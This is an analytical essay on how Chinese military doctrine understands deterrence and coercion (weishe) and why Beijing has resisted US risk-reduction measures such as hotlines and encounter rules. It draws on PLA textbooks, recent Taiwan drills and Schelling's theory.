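# China's views on deterrence and on military risk-reduction talks with the United States

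## Deterrence, risk reduction and the military dispute between China and the United States

China and the United States are nuclear-armed rivals whose ships and aircraft regularly meet in the western Pacific. For decades, American officials have proposed ways to keep these encounters from starting a war that neither government wants, such as hotlines between commanders, advance notice of missile launches and rules of conduct for pilots and ship captains. Chinese officials have accepted some of these measures and refused, suspended or limited others. Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official for nuclear and missile defense policy, made a broader claim in Kim's *Enhancing US-China Strategic Stability in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2021), a collection of essays by American and Chinese specialists. He wrote that every US president since the end of the Cold War had tried to improve the strategic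 military relationship and that China had rebuffed each one.

Explanations differ on why Beijing has been wary of risk-reduction measures that Washington thinks serve both sides. Some hold that China finds a degree of danger useful because it may keep a stronger opponent careful. Others point to the secrecy that protects China's smaller arsenal, or to sovereignty, since agreeing on rules for American patrols can look like consenting to them. Another view is that China also wants lower risk and mainly disputes the terms. A newer question is whether the wariness extends to artificial intelligence, where the two governments have found at least some common ground. Peach (2026) notes in *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached a nonbinding agreement in 2024 that humans should keep control over the use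 of nuclear weapons.

### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making the expected cost of acting too high. A defender can do this by threatening to inflict pain afterwards, or by convincing the attacker that the attack will fail. The American economist Thomas Schelling paired deterrence with an idea for which he had to coin a word, compellence: using threats or limited force to make an opponent do something or stop doing it. (The Chinese military term *weishe*, usually translated as deterrence, covers both.)

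Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, wrote that the difference lay in timing and in who has to make the first move. He gave the example of a car blocking a road. The driver who has parked across the road makes his threat by staying still, and the oncoming driver decides whether to collide. A driver who wants the parked car gone has a harder job. He has to drive so fast that he can no longer stop, so that only the other driver can prevent the crash, and he has to do it early enough for the other driver to get out of the way.

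A deterrent threat can therefore stand indefinitely, while a compellent one needs a deadline. The state making a compellent threat must also specify how far the opponent has to withdraw, because an order to go back, unlike an order to stay put, leaves the distance unclear. Compellence often fails even for great powers. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military officers, cites a review of five empirical studies that put its success rate at about 35 percent.

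Both kinds of threat need an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes he will be safe if he stops. Schelling pointed out that an enemy who expects to be attacked anyway has more reason to strike early, which is what the threat was meant to prevent. Hotlines and launch notices help provide this assurance by letting a government show that it is not about to attack. But reassurance can also remove some of the fear that was holding the opponent back.

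### Limiting weapons and reducing risk

Arms control limits the number, type, deployment or testing of weapons, as the US-Russian New START treaty did by capping warheads. Risk reduction tries to make accidental or unwanted war less likely without limiting weapons, for example through a telephone line between two defense ministries. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that makes military activity easier for other countries to understand, such as the advance notice China gave several countries in September 2024 that it would fire an intercontinental missile into the Pacific.

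Most risk-reduction tools date from the Cold War. In *Reimagining Risk Reduction*, Sokov, Shah and colleagues (2025) trace them to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Washington and Moscow learned that they were well prepared to fight but badly equipped to stop a crisis neither wanted. Over the next three decades, the two governments set up direct lines of communication, agreed to notify each other of missile launches and wrote rules to keep incidents at sea from escalating. China was not involved in that process and has taken little part in such arrangements since.

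Not all diplomats separate risk reduction from arms control, though the distinction is clear enough in principle. In *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, a survey for the United Nations disarmament research institute, Opatowski (2026) found that states have no common understanding of what counts as risk reduction. She sorted a decade of official proposals into eight groups, one of which was arms control and disarmament. China is among the states that have proposed stockpile cuts as risk reduction, with the countries that hold the largest arsenals going first.

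*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, is the Chinese government's fullest recent statement of its position. It denies that any risk reduction measure can apply to all nuclear powers and objects to the "hypocritical approach" of stirring up crises while calling for lower nuclear risk. It proposes instead that nuclear states give up policies that allow the first use of nuclear weapons. An American official who asks for risk reduction, with a telephone line in mind, may therefore receive an answer about American nuclear doctrine. Soviet negotiators likewise wanted agreement on general principles before practical steps, and according to Sokov and colleagues, the United States accepted some rather vague principles in the 1970s to get the practical steps.

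### Nuclear stability and the channels for discussing it

A country has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. Much of nuclear strategy depends on whether each side believes it has this capability, because an attacker who expects retaliation gains little by striking first.

In Kim's collection, Li Bin, a nuclear specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, defines strategic stability in the narrow sense as a situation in which neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis or to race to build more of them. He applies this definition to China's forces. China's early long-range missiles sat at fixed sites whose locations gradually became known, so China developed missiles that move by road or go to sea in submarines. Their survival depends mainly on whether the United States can find them. Few would survive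 a first strike, so even a small American missile defense system worries Chinese planners. China's nuclear force is still much smaller than the American one, at an estimated 600 warheads, though Peach gives an expected figure of 1,000 by 2030.

Chinese writers also use "strategic stability" more broadly, to cover the whole political relationship. Roberts thinks outsiders exaggerate this difference, since American experts worry about the same wider risks under other names.

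A no-first-use policy commits a state to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. China says it has such a policy, without conditions. The United States has declined to adopt one out of concern for allies that rely on American nuclear protection. China's pledge covers only nuclear weapons, so it does not restrict what Chinese fighter pilots may do near American aircraft.

Specialists classify talks on all these subjects by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, Track 2 talks are between private experts, and Track 1.5 talks mix officials with private experts. With China, unofficial talks have often had to stand in for official ones. Washington funded a Track 1.5 nuclear dialogue with China for about fifteen years, until its suspension shortly before 2021. Roberts says one reason for the suspension was that no Track 1 dialogue ever followed. He argues that by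 relying on unofficial channels, Beijing denied the US government the chance to answer official Chinese complaints about US strategy.

### Where the two militaries meet

The two militaries meet mostly on China's side of the Pacific. SCSPI, a Beijing research group, tracks ships and aircraft through open sources. Its 2026 paper, *An Incomplete Report on US Military Activities in the South China Sea*, puts American reconnaissance flights over that sea in 2025 at about 1,200, flown from bases in Japan, South Korea, Guam and the Philippines. It also reports that carrier strike groups entered the sea nine times that year, and that surveillance and survey ships spent a combined 197 ship-days there. The group's director says the flights are contrary to the spirit of the UN Charter, while Washington regards them as lawful operations in international airspace.

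Chinese forces have come near American territory far less often than American forces have come near China, whether one counts sorties, patrols or research voyages. In July 2024 two Chinese H-6 bombers flew with two Russian bombers into the Alaskan air defense identification zone, international airspace where the United States requires aircraft to identify themselves. An American defense official told CBS News that no H-6 had come near Alaska before. The general in charge of North American air defense called the flight China's "first significant show of presence in the air domain" in the Arctic, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NORAD Boss Calls for Better Arctic Awareness*. *Russian & Chinese Incursions into Alaska ADIZ/EEZ (2019-Present)*, a chronology from Senator Sullivan's office, lists the Chinese coast guard's first Arctic patrol in October 2024. *US watching Chinese marine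 presence off Alaska, Arctic Coast Guard chief says* (Fouche 2026) reported that the Chinese presence in the American Arctic in 2026 had included four research vessels by late September.

This imbalance gives the two governments different stakes in the same rule. A rule that keeps a Chinese fighter at a safe distance from an American reconnaissance plane protects both crews, but it also makes the flight easier to repeat. That suits Washington, which means to continue the flights, better than Beijing, which wants them stopped. In Schelling's terms, Beijing's demand is compellence, because the flights are already happening. Chinese officials would not describe it that way. They see American forces as the ones applying pressure, so each government can present itself as the one practicing deterrence.

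The imbalance may shrink. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* that two Chinese aircraft carriers spent nearly twice as many days beyond the first island chain in 2025 as in 2024. The chain is a line of archipelagos that runs from Japan through Taiwan and the Philippines to Indonesia. A Chinese naval group also held live-fire drills between Australia and New Zealand, with so little warning that dozens of commercial flights had to divert.

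A serious clash is most likely over Taiwan or in the South China Sea. Beijing claims Taiwan, a self-governing island to which the United States sells arms. Aircraft from China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), entered Taiwan's air defense zone 3,764 times in 2025, 22 percent more than in 2024, according to Taiwanese defense ministry figures cited by Lin and colleagues. In December, after Washington approved a record $11.1 billion arms package, the PLA rehearsed a blockade of the island. In the South China Sea, China has overlapping claims with several neighbors, including the Philippines, which the United States is bound by treaty to defend. A Chinese destroyer and a Chinese coast guard cutter collided near the disputed Scarborough Shoal in August 2025 during a confrontation with Philippine vessels. The conflict-monitoring organization ACLED considers direct war there unlikely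 but sees a growing risk of miscalculation.

### Weighing the evidence

No single source fully represents China's views on these matters, and the available sources are useful for different purposes. A white paper is the best evidence of the position the government wants to defend in public, but much weaker evidence of its motives. The 2025 white paper is the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in some twenty years, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025), yet it offers little explanation of the current build-up. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thinks more detail was never likely. The white paper also argues against the United States, which it calls "a certain country" in its passages on threats to world security. Each government writes its own official summaries of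 meetings, so a point that appears in both versions is stronger evidence than one that appears in only one.

PLA textbooks and glossaries come closer to professional military thinking. *Evolving Chinese Thinking About Deterrence* (Cheng 2017) draws on a 2011 PLA volume of military terms and a manual on missile campaigns, among other texts. Such books show which concepts and options officers study, but they are not orders, and readers cannot infer from them what Xi would choose in a crisis. They also go out of date. The missile manual, for example, describes a force that China reorganized at the end of 2015. Most foreign readers also depend on someone else to select and translate the texts. Cheng wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, and used his findings to argue for modernizing the American arsenal. That is a reason to compare his reading with others,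 though not to dismiss it.

Chinese scholars often explain reasoning that officials leave unstated, but they work within political limits and do not speak for the state. Li Bin, for example, writes that he sees no evidence that the government plans to abandon no first use, which is an informed judgment rather than a promise from Beijing.

American accounts of private conversations can be franker than China's published statements. Peach reports that at a Track 2 meeting in July 2025, Chinese participants said their country's existing arsenal now seemed too small even for minimum deterrence, meaning just enough weapons to deter an attack. The white paper, published four months later, contains only the assurance that China keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires. But Peach does not name the speakers, whose words come through an American summary, and Roberts was describing the failure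 of a policy he had helped to run. Sokov and colleagues interviewed senior American, British and Russian officials for their study but list no Chinese ones. Their claim that Beijing resists technical steps is better supported than that might suggest, because they quote a working paper, submitted to a nuclear treaty meeting in 2023, in which China likewise denies that any one set of measures suits every nuclear power.

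## What Chinese military texts mean by deterrence

The word *weishe* combines a character for might with one for frightening or overawing someone. Neither character specifies whether the frightened party should refrain from acting or give something up, and PLA reference works do not specify this either. The PLA's 2011 glossary of military terms defines a strategy of *weishe*, in Cheng's translation, as displaying or threatening armed force to make an opponent submit. The entry allows for both offensive and defensive versions.

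Generals Peng Guangqian and Yao Youzhi described two uses of deterrence in *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences that appeared in English in 2005. They wrote that deterrence can dissuade an opponent from doing something or persuade him to do what he ought to do, and that either way he yields to the will of the side making the threat. Peng and Yao counted both uses as deterrence, whereas Schelling gave them separate names because he thought they worked differently.

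The PLA National Defense University, which trains senior officers, published a later textbook with the same English title, *Science of Military Strategy* (2020). Foreign writers sometimes confuse the two books. Clarke (2024), an Australian scholar of Chinese strategy, credits the later one to the Academy. Its full chapter on strategic deterrence defines the term as a form of military struggle in which a state pursues a political purpose by skillfully displaying its strength and its resolve to use it. The display is meant to make the other side expect losses it cannot justify or bear, and so back down, compromise or submit. The chapter gives deterrence the same two functions as Peng and Yao do, but uses a blunter verb for the second, *xiepo* (to coerce).

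The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, hosts an English translation of this chapter beside the Chinese original, but the translation is rough and needs to be read with care. One passage makes China appear to favor "pre-emptive measures", when the Chinese phrase, *houfa zhiren*, means gaining the upper hand by striking second. Another refers to "the day of defeat", apparently because a scanner misread the character for "aim" (目) as the similar one for "day" (日). The original passage is about the aim of subduing an enemy without fighting.

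### Strength, resolve and a message

According to the 2020 chapter, deterrence requires strength (mainly military), the resolve to use it, and a message that conveys both to the opponent quickly and accurately. Without strength, a threat is a bluff. The chapter adds that both sides must reason in similar ways, for instance by wanting to avoid war and limit their losses. Leaders who will fight whatever the losses are hard to deter, so the chapter says officers should study the psychology of the people they are trying to influence.

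The demand for an accurate message is in tension with advice later in the chapter. The chapter says that exercises can be public, secret or something in between. It says a good exercise leaves the opponent unsure whether he is watching routine training or the start of an attack, and that the resulting alarm is part of the effect. It also recommends showing some new weapons only partially, so that the other side has to guess.

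The two pieces of advice are compatible if China makes its limits and resolve clear while keeping its timing and immediate intentions vague. The authors do not explain it this way, but it is the most sensible reading. It also helps explain why Beijing might be reluctant to give advance notice of exercises, since notice would remove the doubt that the textbook tells officers to create.

The 2020 textbook advises communicating with the enemy's decision-makers, directly or through third parties, to tell them where China's bottom line is and what they will get in return if they change course. *Chinese Strategic Deterrence Frameworks* (Sundquist 2023), a paper for a US Strategic Command project, relays a complaint from Taylor Fravel, an American specialist on the PLA, that recent Chinese scholarship on deterrence neglects assurances. The complaint is only partly true of the textbook, because offering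 the enemy something in return is a kind of assurance. But the chapter has no passage on messages that would help both sides sort out an accident, which is the main reason American officials want a hotline.

### The instruments

The chapter describes three levels of nuclear deterrence. At the highest level, a state threatens to disarm its opponent with a massive first strike. At the middle level, it has a force large enough to do damage the opponent would find unacceptable. At the lowest level, it threatens a few cities with a small number of weapons. According to the chapter, all nuclear threats have drawbacks, because the weapons are so destructive that leaders can hardly use them and because threatening another nuclear power invites retaliation.

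Chinese military writers expect more from conventional forces because, in their view, modern precision weapons have narrowed the gap with nuclear ones and are easier to control, which makes threats to use them more believable. Space deterrence means threatening to jam, damage or destroy the satellites that modern forces need for navigation, communications and missile warning. Information deterrence includes cyberattacks and electronic attacks on military networks and on civilian systems such as power and finance. The victim may not know who attacked, and the effects can easily spread to other targets. The writers list these as characteristics of information deterrence and do not discuss the danger that a spreading attack could widen a conflict.

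The fifth type is people's war, Mao Zedong's idea that an invader would have to fight a mobilized population as well as an army. The chapter still ranks it with nuclear weapons as a basic means of Chinese deterrence.

The textbook does not treat economic and political pressure as a separate category of deterrence. It groups such pressure with diplomacy, law and propaganda as support for a military threat. But Sundquist considers diplomatic and economic reprisals the form of deterrence that China uses most often in practice, for example against governments that move toward recognizing Taiwan or that help Chinese dissidents. Trade officials and diplomats therefore do more of this work than the textbook suggests.

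### Raising and easing the pressure

The chapter lists eight ways to put deterrence into practice.

| Method | Examples in the 2020 chapter |
|---|---|
| Creating an atmosphere of war | Leaders' declarations, mobilization orders, air-raid drills, evacuations near the front |
| Displaying advanced weapons | Parades, weapons tests, port visits by warships |
| Holding military exercises | Large or small drills, announced or unannounced |
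| Adjusting deployments | Massing troops, sending missiles or aircraft carriers forward, moving nuclear weapons |
| Raising combat readiness | Public alerts, more patrols and reconnaissance, partial mobilization |
| Carrying out information attacks | Jamming satellites and radars, replacing television broadcasts, cyberattacks |
| Restricting the opponent's movements | Closing off sea areas and airspace, close-in patrols that disrupt routine operations |
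| Striking as a warning | A small missile or air attack on an isolated military or political target |

The list runs roughly from talk to violence, but the chapter does not call it an escalation ladder. According to the chapter, commanders can use the methods singly or together, depending on the threat and the opponent. Rice (2025), in *Understanding Weishe*, a study for the US Marine Corps University Press, arranged them on a scale of rising intensity, and some later references to a Chinese escalation ladder may be based more on his diagram than on the chapter.

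He had some justification, because books on particular parts of the PLA do contain explicit steps. One that Rice quotes divides air force deterrence into three levels. The lowest consists of air shows, weapons tests and routine exercises, the middle of reconnaissance flights and forward deployments, and the highest of electronic attacks and warning air strikes. It advises commanders to get results at a low level if they can and to move up gradually if they cannot. The missile manual that Cheng studied has seven steps, which begin with showing missiles in the media and pass through test launches near an opponent's territory. The last is an announcement that China has lowered its threshold for using nuclear weapons, which is hard to reconcile with an unconditional promise of no first use.

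PLA writers say less about easing the pressure. The 2020 chapter tells commanders to keep checking the effect of their actions, to press hard but within limits, and to keep some room for maneuver. A set of PLA lectures on space operations, also quoted by Rice, goes further. It recommends stepping back when an action proves too provocative and leaving the adversary enough leeway to make concessions.

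However, the chapter also advises that the best time to apply pressure is while the opponent is still weighing his options. An officer who followed this advice would act early in a crisis, when each government knows least about what the other intends. American officials would like the two militaries to be talking at that point, but their Chinese counterparts might have been taught to look most dangerous then.

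### War control

PLA writers use the term "war control" (*zhanzheng kongzhi*) for managing the course and scale of a conflict, but its meaning varies between editions. In *Peace Through Strength*, published by War on the Rocks, former US Army attaché in Beijing Dennis Blasko quotes the 2005 English edition, which defines the objective of war control as preventing war. Clarke finds that the 2013 and 2020 editions treat it more as a theory of how to fight. By his account, the 2013 edition calls for China to hold the initiative so that it can adjust a war's goals, methods, scale and tempo and finish on good terms with fairly limited losses. The 2020 edition, he writes, divides war control into controlling the means of fighting, controlling its pace and intensity, and ending the war at a time of China's choosing.

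Clarke infers that Chinese strategists think they can precisely control a war's intensity. He also thinks they prefer to escalate early to finish early, and cites research by the American scholar Oriana Skylar Mastro on China's wars in Korea and against India and Vietnam. Sundquist likewise finds them confident that careful escalation will bring results with little risk of losing control. His most worrying example is the missile manual's proposal to fire an intercontinental missile with a non-nuclear warhead at an adversary's homeland to show resolve. American commanders would have perhaps half an hour to decide whether the warhead was nuclear, and might well assume that it was.

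Other passages are more cautious. The PLA National Defense University text acknowledges that chance plays a large part in deterrence. It calls for strict limits on warning strikes, in case one grows into a war, and warns against moving hastily from threats to combat. Peng and Yao admit that a mishandled threat could start the war it was meant to prevent, and the space lectures discuss inadvertent escalation at some length.

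PLA writers recognize that escalation can get out of control, but they usually attribute this to a commander misjudging how much pressure to apply, and their remedy is better planning. They write much less about how two careful sides could end up fighting because a pilot makes a mistake or a radar operator misreads a screen. Hotlines and rules of conduct mainly address such accidents, so a strategist who rarely thinks about accidents will see little need for these measures.

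Because these works are textbooks rather than orders, they also leave the hardest decisions to the Party leadership. The 2020 chapter does not indicate who may order a warning strike, or how a commander would know that deterrence had failed and that he should start fighting.

### The 2022 Party Congress

Party leaders have adopted the vocabulary of the textbooks. The general secretary's report to the Communist Party's national congress, held every five years, sets priorities for the whole state, including the PLA. In his October 2022 report, Xi called for a strong "strategic *weishe* force system", which English versions usually translate as a strong system of strategic deterrent forces. In the same sentence he asked for more forces in new domains and faster development of unmanned, intelligent weapons, the subject of much Chinese writing on military AI.

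Rice reads the phrase as a call for a system of coercion in which Beijing can increase or reduce each type of *weishe*. In his account, nuclear forces discourage an opponent from escalating too far, which gives conventional, space and information forces more freedom to apply pressure below that level. Diplomacy and economic power add to the effect. The Party would keep adjusting the pressure until the opponent negotiated or gave in.

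In Rice's account, Mao and Deng Xiaoping mainly wanted to keep larger powers from invading, and relied on nuclear weapons and people's war. Jiang Zemin, who led the Party in the 1990s, raised *weishe* to the level of national strategy and gave conventional forces a bigger role. The concept expanded to space and information later, under Hu Jintao and Xi.

The textbooks support most of this, but the link to Xi's sentence is an inference. Rice assembled his system from PLA books that mostly date from 2009 to 2020, before the speech. He acknowledges that coordinating so many military and civilian instruments would be very difficult. Clarke reports that the Pentagon read the sentence more narrowly, to mean that Xi wanted stronger nuclear forces and stronger conventional forces with strategic reach. The narrower reading is safer as an account of what Xi said, because the rest of the sentence is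 about which forces to build, though Rice may still be right about how the PLA would use them.

### Justice Mission 2025

On December 29, 2025, the PLA's Eastern Theater Command began an exercise around Taiwan called Justice Mission 2025. It was the year's second large named drill, after what Lin and colleagues list as Strait Thunder-2025A. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that the army, navy, air force and rocket force took part, in the Taiwan Strait and in waters north, east, southeast and southwest of the island. The drill covered a larger area than its predecessors, and The Aviationist (2025) noted that some warning zones overlapped Taiwan's territorial waters.

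The drill shows all three requirements of the 2020 chapter. The forces demonstrated strength, and their position close to the island suggested resolve. The command delivered the message in an opening statement, translated by the Global Taiwan Institute (2026), that called the drill a stern warning to "Taiwan independence" separatists and to foreign forces that interfere. The PLA also combined several of the eight methods. For example, it closed off stretches of sea and air in the name of an exercise, which is nearly identical to the chapter's example of a restrictive operation.

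Part of Beijing's aim was to prevent Taiwan's government from moving toward formal independence and the United States from helping it. In a statement that appears in English in Taiwan Security Monitor's *Taiwan Affairs Office*, a Beijing spokesman accused the administration of Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, of engaging in independence activities. The message to Washington was just as plain. In *PLA conducts major drill near Taiwan*, a report for the state newspaper *China Daily*, Zhao (2025) described official posters showing what appeared to be American aircraft and ships blocked outside the island.

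The exercise was also meant to win concessions from Taipei. Clarke argued that Beijing used earlier drills, in 2022 and 2023, to try to push Taipei back toward accepting that Taiwan is part of China, and eventually toward unification on Beijing's terms. The same logic applies to this exercise. The textbook also describes restrictive operations as squeezing the space in which an opponent can move, and each drill closer to the island achieves that more immediate gain whether or not Taipei concedes anything.

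Chinese officials can describe all of this as prevention because they start from the position that Taiwan already belongs to China. The command's statement spoke of defending *guojia tongyi*, which can mean either national unity or national unification. In Beijing's view, the PLA was protecting an existing unity, but to anyone who starts from the fact that Taiwan governs itself, the PLA was trying to change the situation. The 2020 chapter builds Beijing's view into its idea of self-defense, under which China may use military means at any time if someone challenges national unity. Peng and Yao likewise separated a political "first shot" from a military one, so that China could fire first and still regard itself as the defender.

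The drill had serious weaknesses as compellence. It set no deadline, and no concession Taipei could realistically make would have ended the pressure. Clarke thinks Chinese pressure may have hardened Taiwan's resolve because it gives Taipei no assurance that yielding would bring relief.

Analysts also disagree about how much of the exercise was meant as a message. The Global Taiwan Institute thinks the psychological purpose of such drills outweighs their training value. Tang (2026), in *PLA Justice Mission 2025 Further Rehearses Taiwan Invasion Operations*, puts more weight on the rehearsal and sees an effort to keep forces ready all year, probably because Xi has told the PLA to be capable of operations against Taiwan by 2027. Under the textbook's approach, an exercise can serve both purposes, since officers should prepare for war while deterring and be able to switch to combat at any moment.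 An outside observer therefore cannot tell from the ships alone whether they are there to warn or to prepare for combat.

The problem is worse when China announces nothing. A senior Taiwanese security official said in AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026) that more than 100 Chinese naval and coast guard vessels were in the region at one point in early November 2026, a larger naval deployment than for Justice Mission. The official compared China to a bank robber who keeps his gun in his coat pocket, pointed at the teller, to get the money without setting off the alarm.

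The PLA may not have been following the 2020 chapter's advice on unannounced exercises, even though this episode fits it well. Yang (2026), in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, judged that the activity in October and November was probably several overlapping operations and not a single coordinated exercise. Blasko, in his War on the Rocks essay, says more generally that commanders plan PLA training a year or more ahead and that foreigners often connect it with whatever is in the news.

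*PLA's 'silent drills' around Taiwan region?* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, rejected the idea of a silent drill. It insisted that the PLA alone decides what to announce, and praised the PLA's regular presence as "sustained, visible and predictable deterrence". Global Times does not speak for the PLA, and "predictable" is nearly the opposite of what the textbook recommends for unannounced exercises. The editorial was written to make Taiwan's government look panicky, which may explain the word "predictable" better than doctrine does.

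### Deterrence, compellence or coercion

Chinese military writers translate *weishe* as "deterrence", but Cheng objects that the English word leaves out half the meaning and that what they describe is closer to coercion. He also argues that Americans tend to treat deterring an attack as a goal in itself, while Chinese writers treat *weishe* as a means to a larger political end, such as control of Taiwan. The 2020 textbook draws much the same contrast, but in China's favor, describing American deterrence as a strategy for hegemony and Chinese deterrence as one tool of a defensive policy.

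Rice leaves *weishe* untranslated for most of his study but calls the whole system coercion. *Weishe on the Water* (Carraway 2026) also treats the Chinese navy's operations around Taiwan and in the South China Sea as coercion. Li Bin, the nuclear specialist at Tsinghua, reportedly prefers "compellence". That report is second-hand and deserves less weight than the Chinese military texts, which plainly include prevention in the word's meaning as well.

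Blasko thinks Chinese and American ideas of deterrence are much alike. The three conditions in Chinese textbooks match a formula that Admiral Harry Harris used when he commanded American forces in the Pacific: capability times resolve times signaling equals deterrence. In Blasko's view, Washington regards its own operations in the South and East China Seas as deterrence but does not credit China with the same motive, and so risks mistaking a Chinese warning for aggression.

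Blasko also accepts that *weishe* covers both deterrence and compellence, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Americans use "deterrence" loosely too. In War on the Rocks, Blasko himself describes the PLA as trying to deter American reconnaissance flights near China's coast, which in Schelling's terms is compellence. Cheng and Rice are right that the Chinese term is broad, but that alone does not show that Chinese leaders are more aggressive than American ones, who also use military pressure for both purposes and often call it all deterrence.

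No single English word translates the Chinese term in every passage. Rice suggests "deterrence" for the milder activities and "compellence" or "coercion" for the more intense ones, but what the opponent has to do is a better guide than the amount of force. A Chinese fighter that crowds an American reconnaissance plane to make it leave is practicing compellence, even if it never fires a shot. A warning strike in the middle of a war is far more violent, but it may be deterrence, because its purpose may be only to keep the Americans from joining in.

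## The view that danger restrains the United States

A Chinese fighter pilot who crowds an American reconnaissance plane risks his own life as well as the American crew's. Some American officials think Beijing finds this danger useful because it makes American commanders careful.

In December 2013, a Chinese ship cut across the bow of an American warship, the USS Cowpens, less than 100 yards away. In January 2014, Kurt Campbell, who has held senior Asia posts at the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House, tried to explain why nearly two decades of American effort had produced so few rules for such encounters. According to *Inside the Ring*, a Washington Times column (Gertz, 2014), he said the Chinese military sees agreements on such rules as "giving seatbelts to speeders".

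In this view, the fear that a collision near China's coast could grow into a war makes American commanders more cautious about how often they send ships and aircraft on patrol and how close in. A hotline or a rule for encounters would reduce that fear by making a collision less likely or easier to contain, and Washington would then send more patrols or send them closer. Economists call this effect risk compensation, as when a driver has less reason to slow down because a seat belt protects him in a crash. A Chinese government that wants the patrols to end therefore has a reason to reject such measures, even if it also fears a collision.

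### Unequal interest in risk reduction

Former American officials say they heard this reasoning from the Chinese side. For *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Chivvis and Hsia (2026) interviewed 33 people who had served under Biden. The study discusses the search for guardrails, the American term for channels and rules meant to keep rivalry from becoming war. Citing participants in the military talks, they write that Beijing officially rejected such measures on the grounds that better communication would embolden the United States. Beijing proposed that American forces leave the region to lower the risk.

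Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's policy chief, similarly said that Chinese officials seemed to think Washington would treat crisis communications as an excuse to create more crises, in remarks quoted by the Washington Examiner (2023). In *The U.S.-China Crisis Waiting to Happen* (2025), an essay for Foreign Affairs, Campbell wrote that, from Beijing's perspective, a code of conduct would be a "get-out-of-jail-free card" that let American patrols continue because Washington could always get out of trouble.

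Close intercepts add to the danger that refusing a rule leaves in place. Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, wrote in a 2020 memo for Brookings that China relies on dangerous intercepts to "impose risk" on American operations near its coast. He was referring to reconnaissance flights and freedom of navigation operations, in which US warships sail through waters where Washington considers a country's maritime claims excessive. Doshi thought China's incentive to do this might weaken as its forces operated farther from home.

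The International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022) gives the fullest account of why the two governments value safety differently. The group, which works to prevent wars, interviewed Chinese and American experts. The Chinese experts argued that rules for encounters "provide safety" for American operations near China but do less for the PLA, which seldom operates near the United States. One advised the Americans, "Don't come, and then it will be safe".

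The Crisis Group found that China was trying to avoid a crisis, which would interfere with its economic and political plans, but did not want to make operations easy for American forces. So Beijing complied selectively with existing arrangements. Chinese officers usually attended the talks under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 (MMCA), in which the two militaries discuss safety at sea and in the air, but they used much of the time to protest the American presence.

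Other writers apply the idea beyond patrols. The Diplomat's *Why Beijing Isn’t Interested in Setting Guardrails for China-US Competition* (2023) calls China's refusal to set guardrails a form of "Chinese-style deterrence". It argues that without guardrails, Washington has to be cautious about sanctions as well as military moves, and that Washington's repeated requests for guardrails reveal its anxiety. The article cites no Chinese official or text for the claim, so it is better evidence of how an outsider can reconstruct China's reasoning than of what Beijing thinks.

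### The threat that leaves something to chance

Beijing could not plausibly threaten to start a war over a reconnaissance flight, because the war would harm China far more than the flight does. Schelling (1980) addressed this kind of problem in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He argued that a state that cannot credibly threaten to choose disaster can still create a risk of one. The threat is believable because the final step to disaster may happen without anyone deciding to take it.

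In an example published by the History News Network, two people stand at the edge of a cliff. As soon as one gives in, both go free and the other wins a large prize. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other, since both would fall. But one of them can start dancing closer to the edge. He only has to persuade the other that he will accept a higher risk of slipping, not that he would jump.

Close intercepts can endanger crews without anyone in Beijing choosing war. Campbell describes a night in October 2023 when a Chinese fighter flew within ten feet of an American B-52 bomber over the South China Sea. A small error by either pilot could have caused a collision.

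Schelling thought every threat needs an assurance that the other side will be safe if it complies. The threat of collision also includes this assurance, because American planes that stay away are safe from it. A hotline would instead assure the United States that planes that do come will probably be safe, which Beijing has much less reason to do.

However, using danger to restrain the United States also endangers China. The method favors whichever side minds the risk less, and neither government can be certain beforehand which side that is. The United States can also raise the danger itself by sending more ships.

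### When a guardrail changes American conduct

A calculation with invented numbers shows when the argument works. Suppose Washington would gain 2 from a patrol and lose 300 from a clash, and the chance that the patrol ends in a clash is 1 percent. The expected loss is 300 × 0.01 = 3, which is more than the gain, so Washington stays away. If a guardrail then halves the chance of a clash to 0.5 percent, the expected loss falls to 1.5 and Washington sends the patrol. Beijing now faces a patrol that danger had prevented, along with a small risk of a clash where there had been none.

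If the patrol is worth 5, Washington sends it with or without the guardrail, which only halves the risk to both sides. Refusing the guardrail would then leave Beijing at greater risk without preventing the patrol. With these figures, the guardrail changes Washington's decision only for patrols worth between 1.5 and 3.

In practice Washington has patrols of both sorts. If ten are worth 5 each and two are worth 2 each, only the ten valuable patrols go ahead without the guardrail, and the expected number of clashes is 10 × 0.01 = 0.10. With the guardrail, all twelve go ahead, but the expected number of clashes falls to 12 × 0.005 = 0.06, so war becomes less likely even though the United States runs more patrols.

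Whether Beijing should accept the rule depends on how much it minds the patrols themselves. If a clash would also do China 300 units of harm, the lower risk reduces its expected harm by 0.04 × 300 = 12 units. The two extra patrols outweigh that gain only if each does China more than 6 units of harm. A government that sees every patrol as a serious harm could therefore refuse a rule that makes war less likely without being irrational or reckless.

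Washington appears to value most of its patrols highly. The Crisis Group found that the United States increased its presence near China during the first Trump administration because officials thought the operational risks were much smaller than the strategic risk of being absent. Vic Mercado, a former assistant secretary of defense, told the group that if American forces did not operate in the area, "we are ceding to their claims".

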